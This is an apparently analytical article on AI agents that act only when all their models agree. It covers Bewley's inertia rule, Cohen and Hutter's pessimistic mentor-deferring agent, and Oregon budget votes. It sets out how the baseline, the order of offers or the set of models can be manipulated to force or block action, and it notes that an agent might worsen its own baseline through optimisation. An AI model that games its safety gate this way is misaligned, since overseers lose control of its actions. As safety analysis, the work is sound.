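# Steering AI Agents That Act Only When All Their Models Agree

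## The unanimity rule and the three inputs others can change

A unanimity-gated agent follows a default course of action, its baseline, and leaves it only for an option that every model in some set rates as strictly better. The rule comes from economics, where it was first used to explain why people so often stick with what they have. AI safety researchers have since arrived at similar rules while looking for agents that take no drastic action on weak evidence.

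The unanimity rule is attractive because it makes the agent hard to persuade into a bad action. But anyone who wants the agent to stay at its baseline needs only one dissenting model, and anyone who wants it to move may do better by changing the baseline than by improving the offer. The agent freezes when no option passes and it stays at its baseline. Someone can cause a freeze as a safety brake, to prevent harm the agent would otherwise do, or as a denial-of-service attack, to withhold the agent's useful work.

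### Bewley's rule

The rule goes back to the Yale economist Truman Bewley, whose *Knightian Decision Theory* (Bewley, 1986) proposed a theory of choice that removes one standard assumption and adds another. A journal later published the paper, nearly unchanged, as *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002).

His starting point was the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they do not. An urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 shows the difference. It holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third, but the chance of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds, and anyone who names a single figure for it claims knowledge they don't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*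 (2014) uses this urn and explains the alternative, which is to represent a person's belief by a set of probability functions. The set is like a committee whose members each hold one definite opinion.

A committee can disagree, and then it is unclear what the person should do. Bewley's answer has two parts. The first concerns preference: a person prefers one option to another only if its expected utility (its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities) is higher under every probability in the set. This is where he drops the standard assumption, called completeness, that any two options either rank one above the other or tie. The second part is inertia. There is a status quo, and the person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. Writing P for the set of probabilities, s for the baseline and f for the new option:

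**f replaces s only if EU_p(f) > EU_p(s) for every p in P.**

Economists call the first part the unanimity rule, and *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) explains the name by saying that "experts should all agree." Two options are incomparable when some members of the set favour the first and others the second. In the urn, a bet on red and a bet on blue are incomparable. Bewley's theory therefore makes no prediction for Ellsberg's experiments, and he remarks that they neither confirm nor contradict it.

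Bewley treated inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it, so a person who moves to an incomparable option makes no mistake. Inertia protects against one kind of exploitation. Someone who chooses haphazardly among incomparable options may go from A to B to C and back to A, paying a little at each step. Economists call this a money pump. If every accepted option becomes the new status quo, inertia blocks the pump, because each move has to raise expected utility under every probability in the set, and a chain of such moves can't lead back to its start. The guarantee covers only such cycles, so someone can still choose where the agent starts or which improvements it sees.

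The status quo is also not entirely clear, and Bewley gave three versions of it. In the first, it is whatever the person was already planning to do when a new option came up by surprise. In the second, the person foresees that new options may arrive and plans to use one only if that is better than leaving it alone. In the third, people make rough plans and abandon them only when doing so looks like an improvement. Bewley thought this looser version was probably the one to use in applications. In all three the status quo is a plan, so somebody has to decide what the plan was.

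### A running example

Suppose the world is in one of two states, G or B, and the agent's model set contains every probability p of state G from 0.4 to 0.6. An option is a pair of payoffs in utility, the first for state G and the second for state B. The baseline is (5,5).

We now offer the agent (9,4), which gains 4 in state G and loses 1 in state B. Separately, we offer it (10,1), which gains 5 in G and loses 4 in B.

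| Option | Expected utility at p = 0.4 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.6 | Against (5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9,4) | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | accepted |
| (10,1) | 4.6 | 5.5 | 6.4 | refused |

An agent that used a single probability of 0.5 would take both options. The unanimity-gated agent takes the first and refuses the second, because the second is worth only 4.6 at p = 0.4.

It is enough to check the gain at the two end probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6. The expected gain of an option (a,b) over the baseline is p(a − 5) + (1 − p)(b − 5), which is linear in p. Its lowest value over an interval is therefore at one of the ends, so if the gain is positive at 0.4 and at 0.6, it is positive everywhere between them. Bewley points out that with three or more states, the highest and lowest probability of each state may not be enough to recover the preferences, since the set of probabilities can be "round", and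 one has to check every extreme point of the set.

When the agent compares an option with its baseline, it weights a gain by the lowest probability it might have and a loss by the highest. Here, any option that gains in one state and loses in the other must therefore gain more than one and a half times what it loses (0.6 divided by 0.4). With a loss of 4 in state B, the gain in state G must exceed 6. The option (11,1) is worth exactly 5 when p = 0.4, and the agent still refuses it because a tie is not an improvement. Bewley describes the same gap in terms of prices: this agent would pay less than 0.4 for a ticket worth 1 in state G and would want more than 0.6 to issue one, so it does nothing at prices in between.

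That zone of inaction distinguishes incomparability from indifference. If the agent were indifferent between (10,1) and (5,5), even a tiny bonus on one would make the agent choose it. But adding 0.3 to both payoffs of (10,1) raises the worst case only to 4.9, so the agent still doesn't act. The bonus must exceed 0.4 in both states to change that. Someone who wants to keep the agent from acting therefore has some leeway, because small bonuses from the other side won't make it act.

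### Why anyone would build an AI agent like this

Bewley wanted to explain why people rarely bet with each other when they disagree, and why they are slow to buy insurance against vague risks. The case for building the same reluctance into a machine is instead that designers cannot list in advance all the bad things a capable agent might do, and that some of those things cannot be undone.

Current systems give some reason for concern even on ordinary tasks. *DelegationBench* (2026) compared ten language models with human annotators on when an agent should act and when it should check first. Several GPT-family models acted in more than half of the scenarios where the annotators would have intervened. The test used written scenarios, and agreement with annotators is a coarse measure. A simple keyword rule agreed with them more often than eight of the ten models did, although its decision rarely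 changed when the relevant facts changed. Still, the errors that matter most here are actions that should have waited, and some models made them often.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives the best-developed proposal for a cautious agent. The agent is a reinforcement learner, meaning that it acts to collect reward. It holds a probability distribution over a very large collection of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and reward that would follow any course of action. At each step it does the following.

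1. It ranks the world-models by how probable they are given everything observed so far, and takes them from the top until together they account for more than a fixed share β of its belief, say 95%.
2. For each policy (a complete plan of action) it finds the lowest expected reward that any of those models predicts. It picks the policy for which this worst case is highest.
3. It decides whether to act on that policy or to hand the choice to a mentor, who may be a human or some program already known to be safe. To decide, it draws at random one plausible world-model and one plausible model of the mentor, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every policy has a worst case of zero.

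Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and whose occurrence a program could check within given limits of time and memory. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never causes that event unless the mentor has already caused it. Nobody has to define the bad event beforehand.

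The proof relies on a single dissenting model, a copy of the true world-model altered so that reward drops to zero forever once the event occurs. Until the event occurs, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can favor one over the other. If β is high enough, the altered model stays in the set, and any policy that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then either finds something else to do or hands over to the mentor. So a model can hold the agent back without being true, or even likely, as long as the evidence hasn't ruled it out. The safety guarantee comes from this, and it should also interest anyone who wants to stop the agent for other reasons.

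The guarantee applies to an idealised agent that no computer could run in general. Cohen also doubted the agent's usefulness. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, he wrote that he did not know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism high enough to trust (michaelcohen, 2020). The safety researcher Rohin Shah noted in a comment there that such an agent might end up always deferring to its human mentor.

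*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), a successor to the 2020 work, aims for similar behaviour with a simpler method, using one blended prediction in place of a worst case over a set. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it treats a reward of −L, a large loss, as possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. Whenever the value it predicts for itself falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until the prediction recovers. Ebtekar and Cohen present as an advance their bound on how fast the agent catches up with the best of several mentors, since the 2020 result covered one mentor and gave no rate. The agent's models don't vote, but it still hands over control at a threshold, so it seems that anyone able to lower its predictions can trigger the handover.

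### Worst-case pessimism and unanimity

Cohen and Hutter's agent compares worst cases instead of checking whether all the models agree, so it is not quite unanimity-gated. With the baseline at (5,5), the two tests give the same answer, because an option's worst case exceeds 5 exactly when all its expected values do. They can give different answers when the baseline is uncertain.

Suppose the baseline is (10,1), which is worth between 4.6 and 6.4 depending on the model, and the agent is offered (5,5). A worst-case agent switches to (5,5), because its worst case is 5 and the baseline's is 4.6. The unanimity-gated agent keeps the baseline, because the baseline is worth 6.4 under the model with p = 0.6.

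A third test, stricter than both, allows a move only if the worst case of the new option beats the best case of the baseline. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, describe it as the standard approach in machine learning when a company or hospital wants a new policy guaranteed to do no worse than the current one. They object that it is too conservative, since it assumes one set of facts for the new policy and another for the old. Their proposal, which is close to Bewley's, requires the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline in every model that fits the data, with both judged under the same model each time. The table adds the offer (11,2), which is better than (10,1) by 1 in each state.

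| Test, with baseline (10,1) | Offer of (5,5) | Offer of (11,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Better under every model (unanimity) | refused | accepted |
| Higher worst case | accepted | accepted |
| Worst case above the baseline's best case | refused | refused |

The strictest test rejects a switch from (10,1) to (11,2), which pays 1 more in every state, because the worst case of (11,2) is 5.6 and the best case of (10,1) is 6.4. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) defends a more demanding standard than Bewley's for cases such as a new medical treatment versus an established one, and shows that the two standards agree when the status quo pays the same in every state.

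Worst-case pessimism has one advantage over unanimity in resisting manipulation, because it can rank any two options and so the choice does not depend on where the agent starts. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* treats the worst-case rule as a way of completing Bewley's ranking, one that agrees with the unanimous verdict wherever there is one and settles the remaining cases. But the agent loses its reluctance to act when its models disagree. In the example, it swaps (10,1) for (5,5) although the swap is a loss of 1.4 under some of its models. Under both rules, the choice still depends on which models are in the set.

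### What can be tampered with, and by whom

The formula has three inputs. Someone supplies s, someone supplies f, and the set P depends on what the agent has learned. Changing any of these inputs changes what the agent does, even though the rule stays the same.

The first input is the baseline. The agent refuses (10,1) if it starts from (5,5), and refuses (5,5) if it starts from (10,1). Its models and the payoffs are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the default chooses the outcome. Bewley noted that to test his theory properly, experimenters would have to manipulate a subject's initial position, and he found it hard to imagine how they could create the genuine surprise this requires. That is plausible for a person whose baseline is a private plan. A software agent's baseline may be a line in a configuration file, or the state of the world when the task began, and is much easier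 to change.

The second input is the menu, meaning the options, their order and their packaging.

 

Bewley acknowledged that one cannot predict a person's decisions from his theory, even with full knowledge of their preferences. The theory identifies only which choices no other choice beats under every model, and which of those the person would prefer to the status quo. Two people with identical preferences could choose differently from the same options, and neither would then want to switch.

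(9,4) and its mirror image (4,9) both beat (5,5) at every p, with expected values between 6 and 7, but they are incomparable with each other. If the agent sees (9,4) first, it accepts, and (9,4) becomes its new baseline. It then refuses (4,9), because at p = 0.6 switching would lower its expected value from 7 to 6. If it sees (4,9) first, it ends up with (4,9). Bewley thought this indeterminacy might be a defect of the theory or a real feature of how people choose. Because the rule doesn't choose between the two options, a manipulator can determine the outcome by controlling the order in which the agent sees them.

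The way offers are packaged can also affect what the agent does. The agent refuses (10,1) and (1,10) because each is worse than its baseline of (5,5) under one model. Yet accepting both changes would give it (6,6), which is better than the baseline under both models. The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets in 2010 to argue that rational people should not hold sets of probabilities at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports several replies, including that some decision rules for such sets forbid refusing both bets, which Elga has conceded. Bewley's own theory offers a partial defence. An agent that knows both offers are coming would not plan to refuse both, because accepting both is better under every model. An agent that gets the offers one at a time, without expecting the second, can still end up refusing both. Petrik and colleagues found a related effect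 in their setting, where neither of two policies guaranteed an improvement but an even random mixture of them did. Leaving that mixture out of the options would be enough to keep the agent at its baseline.

The third input is the information that reaches the models. The option (9,4) passes only while every model puts p above 0.2. If a message, a data feed or a new component adds one model with p at 0.2 or lower, the agent freezes, however many other models put p above 0.2. True information can also cause this, because a report can widen the range of probabilities whatever its content, an effect called dilation. In systems built from several component models, one hostile component may be able to force the whole system to abstain from answering.

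Three parties might use these inputs. An outsider, such as a trading partner or the author of a web page that the agent reads, can usually change only the menu and the information. The operator who deploys the agent can normally change everything, including the baseline and the choice of models, and often has legitimate reasons to do so. Less obviously, the agent itself can affect its inputs, because its actions change the world from which its baseline is read and it has some say over which evidence it looks at. If an agent scores better when its baseline is worse, ordinary optimisation will tend to worsen the baseline, even without any intent to cheat.

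## School budget votes in Oregon: how a worse default gets a proposal accepted

School boards in Oregon used to need voters' approval each year for any budget above a legal limit. Voters could only accept or reject the board's proposal. If they rejected it, spending fell to a level set long before by state law, called the reversion, which in many districts was too low to run the schools. The voters were in much the same position as a unanimity-gated agent, which also compares an offer with a default that someone else set. Because the reversion varied from district to district, comparing districts gives some idea of how much a bad default helps the person making the offer.

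### The setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out the theory in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model one party, the agenda setter, writes the only proposal, knows the voters' preferences and wants the largest budget that will pass. Economists had usually assumed instead that rival proposals compete until the budget matches what the median voter wants. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind a setter like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that the community needs more schooling than it wants to pay for. Each voter has a favourite level of spending, likes a budget less the further it is from that level, and votes Yes if the proposal is at least as good as the reversion.

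Suppose the deciding voter in the referendum would ideally spend $1,000 per student and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. With a reversion of $800, this voter will accept anything up to $1,200. With a reversion of zero, the limit is $2,000, because spending double the ideal is no worse to them than having no school. The setter proposes the limit each time, so the worse default adds $800 per student to the budget, even though the voter's preferences are the same.

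Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that if one reversion is at least as bad as another for every voter and worse for some, the setter can pass at least as large a budget against the worse one. This is because anyone who votes Yes against the better reversion also votes Yes against the worse one. They also show that when the reversion and the proposal use the same taxes, as is common, lowering a reversion that is already below the median voter's ideal budget never reduces the approved budget. If the reversion is at or above that ideal, the setter can't pass a budget larger than the reversion.

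Romer and Rosenthal imagine a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one, as long as replacing it is worthwhile. But the worse the old bridge is, the more money the department can get from voters, and if it is bad enough, they approve a sum that all of them think is too high. Voters may be better off if the setter can impose some taxes without asking them, because this guarantees some spending after a No vote and weakens the threat.

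### What happened in Oregon

The Oregon reversion was a historical accident. Simplifying a little, Romer and Rosenthal describe it as a base amount, tied to what the district spent in 1916, plus 6 percent growth a year. By 1971, a district with a base of $10,000 could spend about $246,000 without a vote, and a district with no base could spend nothing. Neither the school board nor current spending affected the figure, so high spending is unlikely to have caused low reversions.

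Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the school year 1971–72. Sixty-nine passed one at the first vote, and the others had to vote again. The researchers estimated one equation for the spending per student that the board proposed and another for the share of Yes votes. The spending equation included family income, the cost to a household of an extra dollar per student, the number of students per family, and the reversion. They fitted the two equations together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that made the observed proposals and votes most probable. They also estimated the threshold below which a reversion was too low to keep the schools open, at $211 per student. The average first proposal was $957.

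Boards just below that threshold proposed 14.3 percent more than boards just above it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 25 percent, so the direction is fairly certain but the size is much less so. Above the threshold, by contrast, a reversion 10 percent higher went with a proposal almost 2 percent higher. On these figures, the difference disappears at a reversion of about $430. This is consistent with *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979), where the setter's uncertainty about turnout makes the direction of the effect above the threshold ambiguous. I think the Oregon data are good evidence that a disastrous default raises the proposal, but weak evidence that every small worsening does.

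School boards seem to have asked for nearly as much as they could get. The average Yes vote at the first attempt was 53.5 percent, and Ladha and colleagues calculate that a proposal $50 per student too high would have cut it to 44.6 percent. The threat of closure was real, since schools in some districts closed for several months after a No vote.

Voters also misjudged their default because they overlooked state aid, which districts received whether or not the budget passed. The aid averaged $229 per student. The estimates imply that voters overlooked about 97 percent of it, and are consistent with their overlooking all of it. Boards could therefore add the aid on top of what voters thought they were approving, which raised proposed spending by about 30 percent. Overlooking the aid also made a No vote look more dangerous than it was. Nearly every district would have been above the threshold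 if voters had counted the aid, but in the voters' eyes a substantial number were below it, so their boards could ask for the further 14.3 percent.

Districts with a low base in 1916 may have differed from other districts in ways that the equations miss. A change in the law provides a better test. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon's "safety net" set the reversion to at least the previous year's spending in dollars. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compared elections before and after the change and found that it sharply limited the setter's ability to use the reversion as a threat.

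*Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) found much the same threat at work in Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. It concluded that large districts used inadequate tax bases and the implied threat of closure to get more spending than voters wanted. District size seems to matter in New York too. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1992) studied 544 districts there and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while proposals in small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted. Some proposers therefore make little use of the power that a bad default gives them.

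### Lowering or overstating an agent's baseline

For a unanimity-gated agent, the models take the place of the voters, and a proposal needs all of them instead of half. The argument about worse defaults still works. Let s be the baseline, and let t be another baseline that pays no more than s in any state. Suppose the agent would accept some option f from s. Then for every p in the model set P,

**EU_p(f) > EU_p(s) ≥ EU_p(t).**

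The first inequality is the definition of accepting f from s. The second holds because expected utility is a weighted average of payoffs, and t's payoff is no higher than s's in any state. So the agent also accepts f from t. Lowering the baseline in every state never removes an option from the accepted set, and it may add some.

In the running example, where p runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent refuses (10,1) from (5,5) but accepts it from (4,4). It also accepts (3,3) from (2,2), which is more worrying. If the default really has fallen to (2,2), accepting is sensible, and whoever lowered the default did the damage. But if someone has only told the agent that the default is (2,2), and doing nothing would still pay (5,5), the agent gives up 2 in every state. With the correct default it would have refused, because (3,3) is worse than (5,5) under every model in its set. Oregon's voters made a milder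 version of this mistake when they overlooked the state aid.

An operator could also lower a baseline without meaning to. When Romer and Rosenthal were writing, Congress was considering zero-base budgeting, which would have made federal programmes justify their whole budgets from zero every few years. They worried that this might strengthen the agencies, because overworked legislators would have to choose between the agency's figure and nothing. An AI agent whose baseline resets to "nothing has been done" at the start of every task could have a similar weakness, because almost any offer is better than nothing.

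Overstating the baseline, even in one state, can make the agent refuse a proposal it would otherwise accept. From (5,5) the agent accepts (9,4). If an attacker convinces it that staying put would pay 7 in state B, it takes its baseline to be (5,7). At p = 0.4 this is worth 6.2, against 6.0 for (9,4), so the agent refuses. (9,4) is still better under every model with p above about 0.43, but the agent needs all its models to agree. If no other option beats the false baseline under every model, the agent stays put.

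An agent may more easily discover that its baseline was overstated than that it was understated. If it stays put, it receives the baseline's actual payoffs and can notice when state B yields 5 instead of 7. If it leaves, it never sees the payoffs it would have received by staying.

### Relabelling a safe baseline as a gamble

A risky option can get past the agent without either of these tricks. With a baseline of (5,5), the agent refuses (10.5,1), which is worth 6.7 at p = 0.6 but only 4.8 at p = 0.4. If the baseline is relabeled as (10,0), which is worth between 4 and 6, the agent accepts (10.5,1), because it is better by 0.5 in one state and 1 in the other, and so better under every model. (10,0) isn't a lowered baseline in the sense of the proof, because it gives 5 more than (5,5) in state G. Once the agent accepts (10.5,1), that becomes its baseline, and it refuses the original (5,5),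 since at p = 0.6 it would be swapping 6.7 for 5.

The same method works for many other options. Someone can tell the agent that its baseline is slightly worse than some option x in every state, and then offer x. The agent accepts, and it will refuse to go back as long as a single model rates x at least as high as the old baseline, even though the rule is meant to let a single model that rates a change as worse prevent it. For example, (8.5,1) is worth between 4 and 5.5, and two thirds of the interval of models, those with p below about 0.53, rate it worse than (5,5). Yet an agent that believes its baseline is (8,0) accepts (8.5,1) and stays there.

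This also removes the protection against money pumps, which depends on the baseline changing only when the agent accepts an improvement. If an operator can relabel the baseline between offers, the agent can go from (5,5) to (10.5,1) and back, approving each offer along the way.

In practice the relabelling could be innocent. Suppose a company uses a unanimity-gated agent to manage its software releases. Keeping the current version has a payoff of (5,5). A new version has a payoff of 10 if it is sound (state G) and 0 if it has a fault that corrupts customers' records (state B). On Monday the company asks the agent whether to release the new version, and the agent rejects it because the release is worth only 4 at p = 0.4.

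Now suppose that someone schedules the release for Friday without asking the agent, whose job is to look after the week's plan. Bewley's status quo is a plan, so the baseline is now (10,0), and cancelling counts as the change. At p = 0.6 cancelling would lower the expected payoff from 6 to 5, so the agent leaves the release alone. On Wednesday an engineer offers extra monitoring that would catch some faults early, which turns (10,0) into (10.5,1), and the agent accepts. Both comparisons in its log are correct, nobody has lied to it about a payoff, and the release really was scheduled, but the agent never had a chance to judge whether to schedule it.

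One fix is to let a plan become the baseline only if the agent accepted it under its own rule or a person with the right authority approved it. This seems worth doing, although it needs a reliable record of who approved what. The fix doesn't help if the person who scheduled the release had the authority but hadn't thought about state B.

### A stricter test: twofold conservatism

Another reply is to replace unanimity with the stricter "twofold" test, in which an option's worst value must beat the baseline's best value. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* uses this rule to describe people who know roughly how well or badly each option might turn out but can't compare two options state by state. In experiments on auctions and voting, people often fail to choose an option that is better whatever happens. A designer could build the same limitation into an agent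 as a precaution.

Comparing the proposal's worst value with the baseline's best value does stop a worse default from getting this proposal accepted. With the baseline labelled (10,0), the worst value of (10.5,1) is 4.8 and the best value of the baseline is 6, so the agent refuses. If the label was false and doing nothing still gives (5,5), refusing is safe.

In the software company, though, doing nothing means the release goes ahead. The twofold agent refuses to cancel, since 5 is less than 6, and also refuses the monitoring. It ends up with (10,0), which is worse in both states than what the unanimity-gated agent got. So the rule protects against a false description of the default but makes things worse when the default has really changed.

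It also doesn't block a lowered baseline. If t is no better than s in any state, the best value of t is no higher than the best value of s, so anything that passed against s still passes against t. An operator who knows that the agent uses the twofold rule can therefore replace the gamble with a poor but certain default. If the agent is told that its baseline is (4.5,4.5), it accepts (10.5,1), whose worst value, 4.8, is more than 4.5. It then refuses to return to (5,5), because 5 is less than 6.7, the best value of (10.5,1).

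The agent also rejects more proposals under the twofold rule, because any proposal that passes it also passes the unanimity test, but not the reverse. From (10,0), a unanimity-gated agent accepts any improvement that adds the same amount to both states, however small. The twofold rule requires that amount to be more than 2, the distance between the baseline's worst and best values. That distance grows as the baseline's payoffs in the two states move apart. The paper acknowledges that an agent under such a rule may make very few decisions.

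An attacker can exploit this by making a safe baseline look risky. If both agents are told that their baseline is (11,0), the unanimity-gated agent still accepts (9,4), but the twofold agent freezes.

| Baseline as the agent understands it | Its value across the models | Offer | Value of the offer | Unanimity | Twofold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5) | 5 | (10.5,1) | 4.8 to 6.7 | refused | refused |
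| (10,0) | 4 to 6 | (10.5,1) | 4.8 to 6.7 | accepted | refused |
| (4.5,4.5) | 4.5 | (10.5,1) | 4.8 to 6.7 | accepted | accepted |
| (11,0) | 4.4 to 6.6 | (9,4) | 6 to 7 | accepted | refused |

The two rules agree on any baseline that is equally good in every state. The twofold rule therefore adds protection only when the agent believes its baseline is risky, and in those same cases it may also reject real improvements.

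## A legislature's agenda: how order and packaging decide the outcome

A school board in Oregon put one budget to its voters, who compared it with a default fixed by law. The leader of a legislature has more control because she can bring up one bill after another, and whatever passes becomes the default for the next vote. An AI agent that treats each accepted option as its new baseline is in much the same position as that legislature, so it matters how far a leader can move the outcome just by choosing what to propose and when.

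Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) found in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that the person who sets the agenda can often get exactly what she wants, whatever the initial default. The published version, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (2023), has the same main result.

### The agenda setter's theorem

In the model, an agenda setter, who does not vote, faces an odd number of voters for a fixed number of rounds. In each round she proposes a policy, and the voters choose by majority between it and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the winner of the last round takes effect. The voters are sophisticated, meaning they work out where each vote will lead. The setter can't commit to later proposals, so in each round she proposes whatever suits her best at that point.

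Suppose there are four policies, w, x, y and z. The setter likes w best, then x, then y, and z least. The three voters rank them as follows.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | z, w, x, y |
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 3 | y, z, w, x |

The default is z. Two of the three voters prefer y to z, two prefer x to y, and two prefer w to x. The setter therefore proposes y, then x, then w, and each proposal passes. The voters end up with w, although all three prefer z.

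The political scientist Richard McKelvey pointed out in 1976 that this could happen to voters who think only about the vote in front of them. Ali and colleagues show that it also happens to voters who look ahead. In the last round, the setter proposes her favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the default. A default of z then leads to y, a default of y leads to x, and a default of x leads to w. By the same reasoning, with two rounds left, a default of z leads to x and a default of y leads to w. So when the setter proposes y in the first of three rounds, the voters know that accepting it will end in w and rejecting it will end in x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y. Rejecting y would not keep z, because the setter still has two rounds to go.

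The result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. A problem is manipulable if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, she and a majority of voters both strictly prefer some other policy. Suppose there are finitely many policies, nobody is indifferent between any two, and there are at least as many rounds as policies minus one. Then the setter gets her favourite from every starting default if and only if the problem is manipulable. If a majority preferred x to w in the example, the setter could never improve on x once it was the default, because w is the only policy she likes better.

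When there are only a few possible policies, manipulability depends on preferences. But it almost always holds when policies differ along three or more dimensions and voters judge each policy by its distance from their ideal. It also holds whenever the setter can attach payments to a policy. A setter whose bill covers only one or two issues can therefore gain by expanding it to three, even if the default on the added issues is already what she wants.

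The setter also needs a deadline. In the example, where the default is z, she can't move the policy beyond y if the process can go on indefinitely. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, but all three voters know that she would go on from x to w. Voters 2 and 3 like w less than y, so they vote against x and the policy stays at y. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter without a natural deadline has a reason to invent one.

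### When every voter has a veto

The theorem is stated for majority voting. Ali and colleagues extend it to any veto-proof rule, meaning one under which no single voter's support is necessary, provided the setter is distributing something she can shift between people. If a proposal needs q votes out of n, the setter needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, to get everything she wants. Three rounds are enough under a two-thirds rule, and 100 are enough if 99 voters out of 100 must agree. A rule that requires all 100 is not veto-proof, so the bound does not apply.

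Suppose the setter and three voters are dividing a dollar, and the default gives the setter 40 cents and each voter 20 cents. Under majority rule, the setter can take the whole dollar in three rounds, given a mild assumption about how voters break ties. If every voter has a veto, she can't get more than her 40 cents, because each voter can keep their 20 cents by voting No every time.

Ali and colleagues also prove that under any voting rule, again with finitely many policies and no ties, the setter starts from the default and in each round moves to her favourite among the policies that some winning coalition prefers to the current one. Under unanimity the only winning coalition is everyone, so she first moves to her favourite among the policies that every voter prefers to the default. More rounds don't help her, because any policy that everyone prefers to the new default is also one that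 everyone prefers to the old one, and she would have chosen it the first time if she had liked it better. In the example with four policies, she cannot improve on z even once, since z is voter 1's favourite.

So the dictatorship result doesn't hold when every voter has a veto, which is good news for a unanimity-gated agent, since each of its models has one. Unlike the voters, the agent doesn't look ahead and compares each offer only with its current baseline. This makes no difference here, because a chain of unanimous improvements can't reach any outcome that a single one couldn't.

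The setter can still pick whichever acceptable option suits her, even if the agent gains almost nothing from it. The theorem assumes that she makes all the proposals, but most agents would receive offers from several parties, and then the order of the offers would matter too.

### Order: whoever comes first can shut out the rest

Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, distinguishes choosing which options are on an agenda from choosing the order in which people consider them. He notes that the order has virtually no effect if preferences are transitive and rank every pair of options, because the best option wins whenever it comes up. The unanimity ranking is transitive but leaves some pairs unranked, so the order can matter.

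As before, the agent starts from (5,5), and its models' estimates of p, the probability of state G, range from 0.4 to 0.6. One party offers (16,0), which gives 16 in state G and nothing in state B. Another offers 7.6 in either state.

| Option | Expected utility at p = 0.4 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5), the starting baseline | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| (16,0) | 6.4 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
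| (7.6,7.6) | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

Both offers beat the baseline under every model. If (16,0) comes first, the agent accepts it and then refuses the sure 7.6, because (16,0) is worth 9.6 at p = 0.6. If the sure 7.6 comes first, the agent accepts it and then refuses (16,0), which is worth only 6.4 at p = 0.4. In state B, the agent therefore gets nothing under the first order and 7.6 under the second.

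A party can steer the agent by going first, without controlling its menu or lying. Suppose a company uses such an agent to buy supplies, and a supplier knows that a competitor will send a quote tomorrow. The supplier can send its quote today. If the agent's models disagree about which quote is better, the early one wins.

An obvious remedy is to collect offers for a while and compare them together. The agent then needs a tie-breaker to choose between (16,0) and 7.6, since its models rank them differently. A tie-breaker that picks the higher worst case would choose 7.6, and one that uses the middle probability of 0.5 would choose (16,0). Whoever wrote the tie-breaker therefore decides the outcome, which is probably better than letting the fastest supplier decide it. Collecting offers delays the choice, and if an offer expires before the waiting period ends, the agent must still choose without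 seeing the rest.

### Omission: leaving out the better option

Suppose the setter earns a commission on (16,0), and that (17,1) is also available. (17,1) yields 1 more in each state, so it is better under every model, and an agent that saw both would have no reason to choose (16,0). So the setter leaves (17,1) out. The agent compares (16,0) with its baseline, finds a gain of at least 1.4 under every model, and accepts. Its log records a clear improvement, with no sign that it could have had 1 more in each state.

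This trick works only as long as the setter keeps the better option hidden. If (17,1) turns up later and the agent can still switch, it will, because (17,1) beats (16,0) under every model. The setter needs to hide the sure 7.6 only until the agent has accepted (16,0). After that, the agent won't switch to it, because some of the models rate it below (16,0).

An agent that can look for its own options is harder to fool in this way, but only if it searches widely enough before it accepts. If its search is too narrow, whoever arranges the search results takes over the agenda setter's role.

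### Packaging: splitting a good change and adding a rider

Change A adds 3 to the baseline in state G and subtracts 2.5 in state B, and change B does the reverse. Starting from (5,5), the agent refuses A because it lowers the average payoff by 0.3 at p = 0.4, and refuses B because it lowers the average payoff by the same amount at p = 0.6. Together, A and B add 0.5 in both states, so the agent accepts them as a package.

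| Offer from (5,5) | Result | Lowest expected value | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | (8,2.5) | 4.7 | refuses |
| B alone | (2.5,8) | 4.7 | refuses |
| A and B together | (5.5,5.5) | 5.5 | accepts |
| A, B and the rider | (5.1,5.1) | 5.1 | accepts |
| The rider alone | (4.6,4.6) | 4.6 | refuses |

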